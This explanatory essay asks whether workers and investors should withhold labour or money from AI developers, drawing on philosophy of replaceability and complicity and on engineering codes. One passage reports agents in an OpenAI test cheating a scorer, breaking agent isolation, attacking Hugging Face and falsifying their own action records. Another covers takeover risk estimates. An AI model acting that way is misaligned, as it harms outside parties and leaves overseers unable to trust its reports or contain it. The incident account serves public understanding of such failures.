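# Should engineers and investors withhold work or money from risky AI developers?

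## What does it mean to withhold work or money from an AI developer?

Withholding from an AI developer means declining, for reasons of conscience or strategy, to give it labour, goods or money that one could have given. An AI developer here means a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Most people who could withhold something work outside these companies. They work or invest their savings in adjacent industries, such as chips, cloud computing, power, construction or finance, which supply AI developers but do not train models themselves.

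A chip engineer at NVIDIA, which designs the processors that most people associate with AI, has little room to keep the job and stay out of AI. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion of the company's $115.8 billion revenue, about 93%, in the quarter that ended in October 2026, although some of that revenue came from customers that have little to do with AI developers. An electrician offered a year's work on a new data centre may never learn which company will use the machines inside. Someone who saves through a stock index fund invests in whatever the index contains, including AI companies, without making a decision about any of them.

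An engineer, an electrician and a saver might all think that AI developers are taking unacceptable risks. To act on that belief, the engineer would probably have to quit, the electrician would have to turn down one job, and the saver would have to move some money.

### What a developer needs, and who supplies it

| Input | Who supplies it |
| --- | --- |
| Researchers | People who devise and test training methods; developers hire them from universities and from one another |
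| Engineers | Software, hardware and security staff, whom many other industries also want |
| Chips | Designers such as NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon, and the factories that make the chips for them |
| Buildings | Property companies, construction firms, and trades such as electricians and pipefitters |
| Electricity | Utilities, independent power producers, and the makers of turbines and transformers |
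| Cloud capacity | Companies that rent out computers they own, chiefly Amazon, Google and Microsoft |
| Equity (money in return for shares) | Venture funds, large technology companies and, once a developer lists on a stock exchange, the public |
| Debt (loans and bonds) | Banks, bond funds, private lenders, and suppliers that finance their own customers |

Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, found at least $542 billion in commitments for future computing capacity and infrastructure in Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company publishes before it first sells shares to the public. Computing was already the company's largest operating expense, at $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion.

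Some suppliers fit several rows of the table. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computers to Anthropic, own stakes in it, buy its models and compete with it. So an employee of Google's cloud division who wants no part in AI development works for a supplier, an investor, a customer and a rival developer. SpaceX has agreed to provide up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029. Broadcom, a chip company, heads the list of infrastructure partners with $42 billion in potential financing. Anthropic has also begun to lease data centres more directly, with outside partners finding the land and power and running the sites. An electrician on such a site would work for a contractor to a partner of Anthropic, several steps away from anyone who trains a model.

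It is hard to tell from these figures how much one supplier's refusal would hurt. Anthropic has written software that spreads its work across Amazon's, Google's, NVIDIA's and AMD's chips, partly to depend less on any one supplier. But the prospectus also describes the market for computing as "intensely competitive", so a developer that lost a large supplier could not immediately buy the same capacity elsewhere.

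### The forms a refusal can take

A worker can decline a job offer, resign, refuse one project while keeping the job, or strike with colleagues. A supplier can turn down a contract. An investor can skip a funding round (when a company raises new money), sell shares, or exclude a company from a fund. The last two are forms of divestment, which means selling or declining to hold a company's shares or debt for ethical reasons.

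Most of these are kinds of exit, which means trying to change an organisation by leaving it, boycotting it or selling its shares. The alternative, voice, means trying to change it from within by arguing, voting, petitioning or reporting. Refusing a single project and going on strike both fall somewhere between the two, since the worker withholds labour but stays in the organisation to argue.

Paul Christiano is a clear case of voice. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and he once led OpenAI's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, reported that Christiano wrote at the time that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not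 on track to reduce the risk of a catastrophic loss of control to an acceptable level. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, finds this incoherent, arguing that someone with these beliefs and power at the company undermines his own position by sitting on its board. The objection has some force, but it relies on one of two very different assumptions, either that Christiano would do more good by leaving or that staying is wrong whatever good it does.

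Whether an investor's money reaches a developer depends on the market. In the primary market, a company sells new shares or debt and receives the money. In the secondary market, investors trade existing shares with one another and the company receives nothing. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that contains the prospectus, describes an offering in which the company is selling new shares and some existing holders are selling theirs. Anthropic states that it "will not receive any proceeds" from the holders' sales, so the money paid for those shares would go to the holders. An investor who skips a funding round is therefore withholding money from the developer itself. An investor who sells shares on the stock exchange is transferring them to another investor, and any effect on the company would be indirect, such as through the share price.

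### Why some people judge the risk too high

In November 2026 Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, hosted by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks. He opened by claiming that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that by "takeover" he meant that AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth as humans do now, and that anyone who tried to stop them, even a US president, would be about as effective as one person trying to stop the US military. Christiano said it was hard to put a number on "high", but he thought the odds over three years were something like a coin flip if development goes as fast as possible.

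He gave shorter-term estimates in a podcast interview a few days later, speaking as a private citizen and not for the board. He put the risk of AI takeover over the next year at more like 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers race ahead without precautions, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). In the interview itself, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government would arrive within a year without a slowdown.

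These are one expert's judgements, and there are no past takeovers to check them against, but the reasoning behind them is easier to examine. Training rewards a model for scoring well on a task, which is not the same as helping people, and Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports Christiano's and Hinton's worry that models are learning to game the grading. Models can also detect that they are being tested and adjust, so good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of how they will behave afterwards. Christiano also doubts that developers could stop in time if things went wrong. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes him as saying that "our brakes" may already be "not good enough". Christiano wants developers to stop training bigger and smarter models until they have better brakes.

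An incident in July 2026 made these worries more concrete. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, models that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer, when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group. They published their report as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

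In the sequence they reconstructed, the test mistakenly included some impossible tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks started looking for ways to cheat and found a channel through which they could leave messages for other agents, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 1,200 agents used this message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. They divided up the work of fooling the automated scorer. Roughly 700 went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face, apparently more to find out how the scorer worked than to steal the answers. They joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Some also learned to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts that the researchers evaluated contained successful falsifications, all on a small scale. As far as the researchers could tell, the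 check that the agents were trying to beat did not exist.

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information, although the three researchers say that no redaction removed anything important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

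The agents were working toward a passing score, and nothing in the report suggests that they were seeking power over anybody. The incident supports the narrower but still uncomfortable claim that a leading developer's agents got round the barriers it had put between them, cooperated at a scale no one had planned, and harmed an outside company. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) called the attack a "warning shot" and reported researchers' view that better security controls alone will not prevent similar ones.

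The developers' next steps can support either side. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had also taken unauthorised actions in tests, took steps to pause training while they investigated, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. But OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August, two days after the METR report came out, it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

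### The case that the pace depends on institutions

Other researchers take AI just as seriously but reject much of this picture. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in capabilities. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years and a more capable model does not by itself shorten them. Narayanan and Kapoor made a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. It also counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, even though they were transformative.

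Kapoor and colleagues observe that some of the AI industry's fiercest critics share its chief executives' assumption that superintelligence would overcome such bottlenecks. Critics who believe this naturally concentrate on slowing the technology down. Kapoor and colleagues would put more effort into resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, partly because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available whatever happens. They grant that slowing down can gain valuable time. Still, if they are right, an engineer who hopes to reduce the danger might do more by working on the security of hospitals or power grids than by slowing one developer a little.

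The two camps disagree most sharply about whether AI can take over AI research itself, which could make progress outpace every institution at once. Christiano points to the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems produced in about a month. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between tasks whose success is easy to verify, where AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. Both observations can be true, because proofs are among the easiest work to check. The disagreement depends on how much of AI research consists of experiments with a clear score, which neither side has settled.

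The argument that institutional bottlenecks slow AI's effects seems weakest for accidents like the one involving Hugging Face. Institutions slow the effects that depend on hospitals, courts and firms changing how they work. In July, agents in a developer's own test reached another company's systems without any institution having to adopt anything first.

### Two questions that come apart

People who agree about the risk can still disagree about what to do. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the danger, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, as Nolan reports. Hubinger was still at the company. They could agree on the level of risk but disagree about whether it is wrong to take part, or whether leaving changes anything.

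Suppose the electrician believes that the data centre will help a reckless company and that wiring it would be wrong. Suppose also that the contractor can find a replacement by tomorrow morning. The counterfactual effect of a refusal is the difference between what happens if the electrician refuses and what would have happened otherwise. Here it is probably less than a day's delay. Replaceability, the degree to which someone else would supply the same work or money, is almost complete. The electrician can still think it wrong to do the job because of complicity, which is moral responsibility for contributing to a wrong that others commit. That worry does not obviously go away just because someone else was ready to do the work.

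Now suppose the chip engineer sees nothing wrong with designing AI processors, but is the only person who understands one part of the next design. Resigning mid-project would delay it by months, but the engineer has no moral objection to the work that would be a reason to resign. A colleague in the same position who also had no moral objection, but strongly wanted AI to slow down, might resign purely as a tactic.

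Developers also reason about replaceability. Gibbs reports Christiano's account that companies keep pushing forward even when they recognise the problems because they think "if I don't do this, someone else will". Each company may be right about that, and he warns that the result could be a race to the bottom.

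## Is a person responsible for harm if someone else would have done the same work?

According to Christiano, AI companies reason that someone else will do the work if they do not. Philosophers have long discussed this argument, mostly in relation to weapons. In 1973, Bernard Williams applied it to a fictional chemist named George in *Against Utilitarianism*.

George has just finished his doctorate and is struggling to find work. Poor health rules out some jobs. His wife has to work, and the strain is harming the family, especially their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he cannot accept, because he opposes chemical warfare. The older man replies that he is not keen on it either, but the laboratory will carry on regardless. If George refuses, the job will certainly go to someone without such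 scruples, who will probably push the research harder.

A consequentialist, someone who judges acts only by their outcomes, would normally tell George to take the job. His family would be better off, and the weapons research would probably go more slowly. Williams doubted this answer because he thought it ignored people's special responsibility for their own actions. He connected this responsibility with integrity, which MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, explains as acting according to one's deepest moral commitments. A defender of integrity would let George refuse even though the rival will do more damage, because that damage would be the rival's doing.

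Williams thought a consequentialist could not justify George's refusal by counting how wretched the job would make him. If taking the job is right, George's guilt about it is a mistake, and a consequentialist should give a mistaken feeling little weight, or perhaps none. Taking the job wouldn't set a bad example either, since hardly anyone is watching George. So if George may refuse, the reason must be something other than the results.

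Jonathan Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of a paper he published in 1975, objects that keeping this kind of clean conscience usually leaves other people worse off. He grants that we may admire someone who cannot bring himself to do such work. But a trait can be worth having in general and still lead to the wrong decision in a particular case.

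MacAskill grants that Williams is right about George but thinks few real careers are like George's. Many graduates have no settled commitment against an industry, and others have a commitment that rests on a mistake. A climate campaigner might refuse to work for a petrochemical company because she cares about emissions, even though emissions would be no higher if she took the job and gave much of her salary to good causes. MacAskill points to Friedrich Engels, who hated his job at a capitalist firm but kept it to pay for Karl Marx's research and printing. Engels arguably showed more integrity by staying than he would have by quitting.

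The Engels case matters for engineers who worry about AI because whether integrity gives them a reason to refuse the work depends on what they are committed to. If an engineer's deepest commitment is to preventing a catastrophe, she can't decide whether to refuse on grounds of integrity alone, because she also has to consider what refusing would do. Williams's argument has more force for an engineer whose commitment is to not building dangerous things herself. It gives George's rival no reason to refuse the job, since taking it wouldn't compromise his integrity.

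### Making no difference, and making a small one

Glover's paper begins with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons and says, truthfully, that someone else would otherwise do it. This excuse is too broad, because it would also cover a hired killer or the supervisor of a gas chamber at Bergen-Belsen, jobs for which there would always be another applicant. Glover was defending consequentialism, so he could not declare the outcome irrelevant. Instead, he looked for effects that the scientist had overlooked.

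A scientist who turns the job down is free to look for more useful research. Taking the job would make such work a little more respectable among colleagues. Refusing openly has the opposite effect and lets the scientist campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. Glover thought that taking the job and quietly working as slowly as possible, as a consequentialist might suggest, would require constant deception, which people find hard to confine to one part of their lives. Small effects can also build on themselves in what he called spirals, as when people abandon a currency, confidence in it falls, and more people abandon it.

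Glover thought that these effects would often justify refusing, but not always. Few people attract as much attention as Bertrand Russell did, and Glover imagined an obscure scientist with a large family and almost no chance of other work, who might be right to accept. He may have underestimated what an unknown person can do. *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026) describes Jacob Coxon as "not a star" when he resigned from Anthropic, yet his announcement drew more than 115 million views. Most resignations presumably attract no attention, though, so Coxon's is a poor guide to the likely effect of another.

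One reply to the scientist is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, thought the answer depends entirely on how one describes the act. The result would be terrible if every scientist worked on chemical weapons, but if every scientist took such a job only when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it, the result would be the same as if none of them did.

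A different excuse is that one's contribution is too small to matter. Glover replied with a story in which 100 armed bandits arrive at a village where 100 people are sitting down to lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's meal. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, until one of them notices that every bowl contains 100 beans and that nobody would miss a single bean. So each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has done any of them noticeable harm. Glover concluded that where harm is a matter of degree, each person's share of it counts, even if the share is too small to notice. He called this the principle of divisibility.

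Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, adapts one of several related cases from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A torture machine has a thousand switches, each controlled by a different person. Each switch raises the current by too little for the victim to feel, but all thousand together cause agony. Parfit answered that a harm can be real and count morally even if nobody can perceive it. Kagan doubts that this works for pain, because it is hard to make sense of a pain that gets worse without feeling any worse.

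Parfit and Kagan are both wary of dividing a group's total effect equally among its members. Suppose five people join a rescue that saves 25 lives, when four would have been enough. Equal division would credit each of them with five lives. It wrongly implies that the fifth rescuer did well to join even if he could instead have saved someone else, who then died.

An AI takeover either happens or does not, so it seems more like what Kagan calls a triggering case than like the stolen beans. In a triggering case, most acts change nothing, but one sets off the whole harm. His example is a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Twenty-four purchases have no effect, and the twenty-fifth makes the butcher order another crate. A customer who does not know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer, or one chicken on average. More generally, if *n* people act, producing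 a total harm *B* and a total good *g*, and one of them unknowingly triggers the harm, the expected result of each act is (*g* − *B*)/*n*, which is negative whenever the harm outweighs the good.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replies that people usually know more than Kagan assumes. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. Richard would print 25,000 next month only if sales this month passed 18,000. Kagan's reasoning implies that buying a shirt causes about one more to be printed, on average. But anyone who knows Richard's sales history should expect almost no effect, because their purchase has virtually no chance of being the one that pushes sales past 18,000. Budolfson thinks real supply chains contain similar buffers. For example, someone who turns off the lights at home has essentially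 no effect on how much power the plants generate.

Whether Kagan or Budolfson is the better guide for a particular worker depends on how much slack there is. A contractor with spare electricians and a few spare weeks will absorb one refusal completely, but a developer waiting for the only person who understands part of its system will not. Developers compete hard for computing power, so there is probably less slack in the supply of chips than in the supply of Richard's T-shirts. Budolfson's objection also depends on fairly reliable knowledge that the threshold is far away, and nobody knows how close a given training run is to producing a model that its developer cannot control.

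### An illustrative calculation

The argument about outcomes fits into one line:

expected harm of taking part = added harm if nobody replaced the person × (1 − replaceability)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a developer's work adds one percentage point to the probability that AI kills everyone, and that 10,000 people contribute equally to it. Each of them adds one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths for each contributor whom nobody would replace. If replaceability is 95%, the expected harm of taking part is 5% of that, or 400 deaths. At 99.9% it is 8 deaths, which would still be an extraordinary amount of harm for one person's job to cause, and it reaches zero only if replacement is perfect.

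This reasoning depends heavily on the assumption that everyone contributes equally, which Budolfson would object to. The true figure might be close to zero for many contributors and far above the average for a few.

Taking part can also reduce expected harm. Suppose the person's work makes models easier to control and lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million. The added harm is then −8,000 expected deaths, and at 95% replaceability taking part prevents 400 of them. In George's case, taking part reduces harm because his rival would do more harm than he would. If the rival would do 120% of the harm George would, replaceability is in effect 1.2, and an added harm of 8,000 expected deaths becomes −1,600.

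MacAskill judges such cases by the difference between what the person does and what a replacement would have done. He uses this to explain why people admire Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than a replacement would have. Some people defend working for a careful AI developer on similar grounds, but the strength of that defence depends on the evidence that a less careful rival would gain if they refused.

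People often overestimate how easily workers can be replaced. Ben Kuhn notes in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* that many firms hire every qualified person they can find, so a refusal leaves them one employee short. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, promoted the idea of replaceability early on and later put less weight on it. Todd (2015) explains in *‘Replaceability’ isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* that a skilled job often goes unfilled when someone turns it down, because there is no suitable substitute.

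Todd (2012) argued in the thesis *Which ethical careers make a difference?* that a refusal sets off a chain of replacements, and that its full effect includes every link. Suppose a researcher turns down one developer, which then hires somebody from a rival. The first developer has lost nothing, but the rival now has a vacancy. If good researchers are scarce, the AI industry ends up one short, even though the original post was filled within a week. Someone who objects to one reckless company should therefore ask how easily that company could replace the researcher, while someone who objects to the whole race should ask how easily the industry could, and the answers may be quite different.

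### Taking part without making a difference

Some philosophers think a person can be responsible for a harm even if their work made no difference to it. In the best-known account, *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz holds that people are accountable for a wrong they commit together if they intentionally take part in it, "independently of the actual difference" each of them makes (quoted in Pauer-Studer, *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*). They are accountable because they have a participatory intention, meaning an intention to do one's part in something a group does together.

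One of Kutz's cases is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. Thousands of airmen took part, and probably no single one changed how many people died. Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, explains that they still have a lasting moral connection to the firestorm, which somebody at home in Iowa does not have, and that this connection calls for regret, memory and self-scrutiny. We would think there was something wrong with an airman who said he did not care what happened because he had no effect on the death toll.

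Another of Kutz's cases is close to that of a chip engineer. An engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe they go into land mines as well as consumer products. The engineer may have doubts about the company's aims, but Kutz thinks working with it constantly is enough to make the engineer complicit. He judges Miriam just as harshly. She is a researcher with pacifist leanings whose university laboratory takes money from the US Defense Department. Miriam says she only works in the lab, but Kutz replies that her work there makes sense only as part of the larger project.

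Pauer-Studer agrees with much of this but thinks it relies too heavily on people's mental states. Some people are so good at rationalising that they feel no tension between what they do and how they describe it. She would ask instead whether the description is coherent, given the organisation's aims and rules. A basketball player can break a rule now and then, but cannot reject the rules altogether and still be a basketball player. Similarly, a researcher whose job is to make a developer's models more capable cannot plausibly claim to be doing pure mathematics, even if he sincerely believes it.

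The legal philosopher John Gardner thinks that accomplices make a difference through the people who commit the wrong. This conflicts with Kutz's view less than it seems to, because a person can cause something even if others could have caused it. An electrician who wires a data centre supplies it with power, even if another electrician would otherwise have done the same work.

Justice Everywhere's *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* criticises arms exporters who intend to sell whether or not the sale makes a difference. This suggests a way to test the excuse that someone else would have done the same work. Exporters who would have sold the weapons even without a rival can't defend the sale by saying that a rival would have supplied them anyway, because that was never their reason for selling. Engineers can likewise ask whether they would still take the job if nobody could replace them.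 Antonin accuses engineers of using "someone worse will do it" to shrug off responsibility, which is a fair criticism of those who would still take the job.

### Who is more complicit?

Kutz's principle applies to a great many people but gives little guidance on how responsible each of them is. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), the physician Chiara Lepora and the philosopher Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree. It increases with how essential a contribution is, how close it is to the wrong, how much the contributor knows, and how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose. A person can be complicit without sharing that purpose. Complicity is a reason against an act, but other reasons can outweigh it.

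AI developers are accused of imposing an unacceptable risk on everyone else. Hardly anyone who works for them intends a catastrophe, but if the accusation is true, they are doing wrong now, whether or not anything ever goes wrong. The table applies the four grades to the wrong of imposing that risk.

| Contributor | How essential | How close | How knowing | How intended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
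| Researcher who trains models | Varies from rare specialists to people with many substitutes | Does the risky work directly | Usually very well informed | Intends to make models more capable, which is where the risk comes from |
| Chip engineer | Developers cannot do without chips, but often can do without any one engineer | One or two sales away | Knows the main use of the chips | Intends faster chips for customers that include developers |
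| Electrician | The site needs electricians, but rarely a particular one | Several contracts away | May not know which company will use the building | Intends to get a building working |
| Holder of an index fund | Supplies no money to the company by buying existing shares | Separated by the fund and the stock market | May not know what the index contains | Intends to save for retirement |

On this account, the researcher bears by far the most responsibility if the developer is acting wrongly. Coxon, for example, spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of data. Someone in that position cannot say that the risky activity is other people's work.

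The chip engineer's responsibility is harder to judge. Her work is a step removed from AI development, but one design may end up in the computers of every leading developer, so she contributes to more of the risk than a researcher at any one of them. Her position is much like that of Kutz's engineer with the control modules, except that most uses of AI chips are harmless or useful, which reduces her complicity but doesn't remove it.

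The electrician's responsibility seems slight and depends mainly on what he knows. If he learns that the building is for a developer he considers reckless, he can no longer plead ignorance, though he is still easy to replace and his work is far removed from training the AI. He would become more complicit if he took on a specialised job that was essential to finishing the project.

An index fund holder seems to have little complicity. Kutz's principle requires an intention to take part, and a person who buys the whole market is not really trying to act with OpenAI or Anthropic. The case for complicity is stronger for a saver who picks AI developers because they are racing ahead, and for a venture investor, whose money goes to the company itself.

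### Häggström's argument about risking everyone's lives

Engineers and investors can be complicit only if developers are doing something wrong. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) argues in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that they are. He asks the reader to imagine sitting in a taxi with two close family members as a bridge ahead begins to lift. Any sane passenger would decline the driver's offer to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car.

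Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who at the time was deciding whether to release GPT-5. He acknowledges that, unlike in the driver's case, nobody can calculate the probability that a new model will lead to disaster. A useful model does far more good than saving five minutes, but billions of lives are at stake instead of four. The driver also asked his passengers, whereas Altman has not asked the people he would put at risk. Häggström thinks these differences, overall, give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has.

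Häggström would not object to a one in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of catastrophe, since crossing the street probably carries a greater risk. He is less sure about a one in a million chance. Multiplying that chance by 8 billion people gives 8,000 expected deaths, "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. But he is reluctant to justify a prohibition by this calculation alone, because decision theorists still disagree about how to handle tiny probabilities of enormous harm.

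That caution concerns a different case from the illustrative calculation, although both involve a risk of one in a million. Häggström's figure is the whole risk from releasing a model, while each contributor's is a share of a 1% risk that 10,000 people create together. If all 10,000 ignore their shares because they are tiny, the group ignores the whole 1% risk, which is the same mistake the bandits made with the beans.

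The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that each person name their "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction they would accept in return for continuing to develop AI. Häggström reports that Aaronson's is 2%. Häggström does not give his own, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He also warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model, because if every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

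Häggström argues that the reply "someone else would do it" may explain why companies race but does not excuse them. He compares this reasoning to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. The excuse looks especially weak when every company uses it. If there are five developers and the others would replace any one that stopped, no developer makes a difference alone, but together they create the entire risk.

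His argument concerns companies. It establishes a duty for their employees or suppliers only if combined with either a calculation of the effects of refusing or an account of complicity such as Kutz's.

### Benefits, families and disagreement

Aaronson accepts 2% because other dangers could also wipe out humanity and AI might save us from them. AI might also cure diseases. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths. A year's delay would then mean 60 million more deaths, while each percentage point of extinction risk equals 80 million expected deaths. The delay would be worth it if it lowered the risk by more than three-quarters of a percentage point. If AI would prevent only one death in ten, a reduction of less than a tenth of a point would be enough.

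Delay comes out better in these sums if the risk is anywhere near Häggström's estimate and delay would reduce it. It is far from certain that it would, since a year's delay may achieve very little if nobody works out how to control the models in that time. But a pause in AI progress might postpone cures by less than it seems, because clinical trials would still take years, as Kapoor and colleagues point out.

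Replaceability shrinks the harm and the good a worker would add by the same proportion, so it cannot change which is larger. But it does not shrink what his family would lose if he refused. Suppose the electrician's share of the risk is one in a billion, which is 8 expected deaths if nobody would replace him. At 99.9% replaceability, that falls to 0.008. A year's wages for a family with no other income could reasonably outweigh that, and his case for doing the work gets stronger the more replaceable he is.

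The same reasoning gives a well-paid researcher much less of an excuse, since other employers would gladly hire her and her share of the risk is larger. Coxon left two months before the shares that were part of his pay would have become his. That was a real sacrifice, but probably not the kind of hardship George faced. MacAskill thinks it plausible that no one is obliged to do something that demands too great a personal sacrifice. That would excuse George from having to refuse the job, and it may excuse many electricians, but it does not make the work good.

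Disagreement over the probabilities is harder to deal with. Mattila reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that David Krueger, who helped set up the UK's AI Safety Institute, thinks human extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course. Many other researchers find such estimates absurd. In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen suggests that some of them dismiss the danger altogether because they find it implausible that an AI would go rogue, though that is only part of the case. He thinks the more basic problem is the power that superintelligence would give people, including the power to make other dangerous technologies.

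Someone who cannot tell who is right should not treat the risk as zero. An engineer who thinks there is a one in ten chance that the pessimists are right, and who takes their figure to be 10%, should put the risk at 1% or more, which is the taxi driver's gamble again. Häggström adds that the burden of proof should fall on developers, because they want to impose the risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of disaster at 10% to 25% in 2023, which weakens the developers' case. By the same reasoning, though, the engineer should also count possible benefits, such as cures, even if they are unlikely.

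Disagreement about the risk reduces a person's blame more than it weakens their reason to refuse. A chip engineer who has looked into the arguments and honestly concluded that the risk is negligible may be mistaken, but she is not knowingly helping to endanger anyone. A colleague who does the same work but thinks there is a one in ten chance of catastrophe is much more to blame, because by his own estimate he is helping to take a risk he would never accept in everyday life, such as when taking a taxi.

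## What do professional codes and the law ask of engineers who think a project is dangerous?

The best-known professional code for computing, from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2018), makes the public good "the paramount consideration". It requires computing professionals to report signs of risk that might lead to harm. If their leaders do nothing, they may need to blow the whistle, though the ACM warns that careless reporting can itself be harmful. When they decide whether to take an assignment, their own "ethical judgment should be the final guide". That line appears under a principle about competence, so it may be intended mainly for people who are unqualified for the work, but its wording is broader.

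Many chip and power engineers belong to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, or IEEE. Under its code of ethics, members agree to put public safety, health and welfare first and to disclose promptly anything that might endanger the public. The code has no clause on refusing dangerous work.

The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) also puts public safety first, and gives more detail on what to do after a disagreement. If an employer or client overrules an engineer and this endangers life or property, the engineer must notify that employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate". Engineers may not complete or sign plans that break engineering standards. If the client insists on such plans, they must tell the authorities and withdraw from the project, whereas the ACM leaves the decision to withdraw to conscience.

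The codes still restrict what engineers can disclose. The ACM lets members disclose confidential evidence that someone has broken the law or its code, but only to appropriate authorities. The NSPE forbids disclosing confidential information without consent unless the law or its own code allows it.

### Who can punish an engineer

The ACM wrote its code for everyone who uses computing in a way that affects others, but it can discipline only its members. Under the procedures in place in 2022, its penalties ranged from a letter of admonishment to expulsion. Expulsion is also the IEEE's harshest penalty. The ACM hoped to put computing workers on a par with doctors and lawyers, according to Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018). But expulsion from the ACM doesn't stop a programmer from working, as the loss of a medical licence stops a doctor from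 practising.

Engineers who need a licence to work can lose their livelihoods if they lose it. In the US, state boards such as the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2026) license professional engineers and act against people who practise without a licence. Most states exempt engineers employed by manufacturers to design products, so a chip engineer at NVIDIA normally needs no licence. Software engineers rarely have one either. The national council that writes the licensing exams introduced a software engineering exam in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 candidates had taken it.

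A structural engineer who approves a data centre's frame can lose their licence, but a researcher who trains a model inside it has no licence to lose. Electricians often need licences too, but these cover safe wiring, not what the customer does with the power.

A professional society would also struggle to organise a boycott of AI developers. The NSPE used to ban competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners on safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that defence, holding that such concerns called for lawful regulation and did not justify private restraints on the market (NSPE, 2026). Individual engineers and firms remained free to refuse to bid. A society that told all its members to turn AI developers away might well run into the same antitrust law, and unions face separate limits on boycotts.

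### Escalation, and whether refusing is a duty

Engineering ethics courses usually teach a sequence of steps for raising concerns. The engineer first tells whoever is in charge, preferably in writing. If that fails, she goes to senior managers or the board. If the danger is serious and the company does nothing, she reports it to an outside authority. She can refuse to do the work at any stage, and resign if her employer won't accept that. This process gives the employer a chance to fix the problem or explain why there isn't one, but it works badly when harm may occur before the process ends.

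Three engineers at BART, the San Francisco area's rail system, went through part of this sequence in the early 1970s. When their managers did not act on their warnings that the automatic train control was unsafe, they took the matter to a board member. It reached the press, and BART fired them in March 1972. They were proved right that October, when a train failed to slow down and ran off the end of the track at Fremont. The engineers sued, with a supporting brief from the IEEE, and settled out of court.

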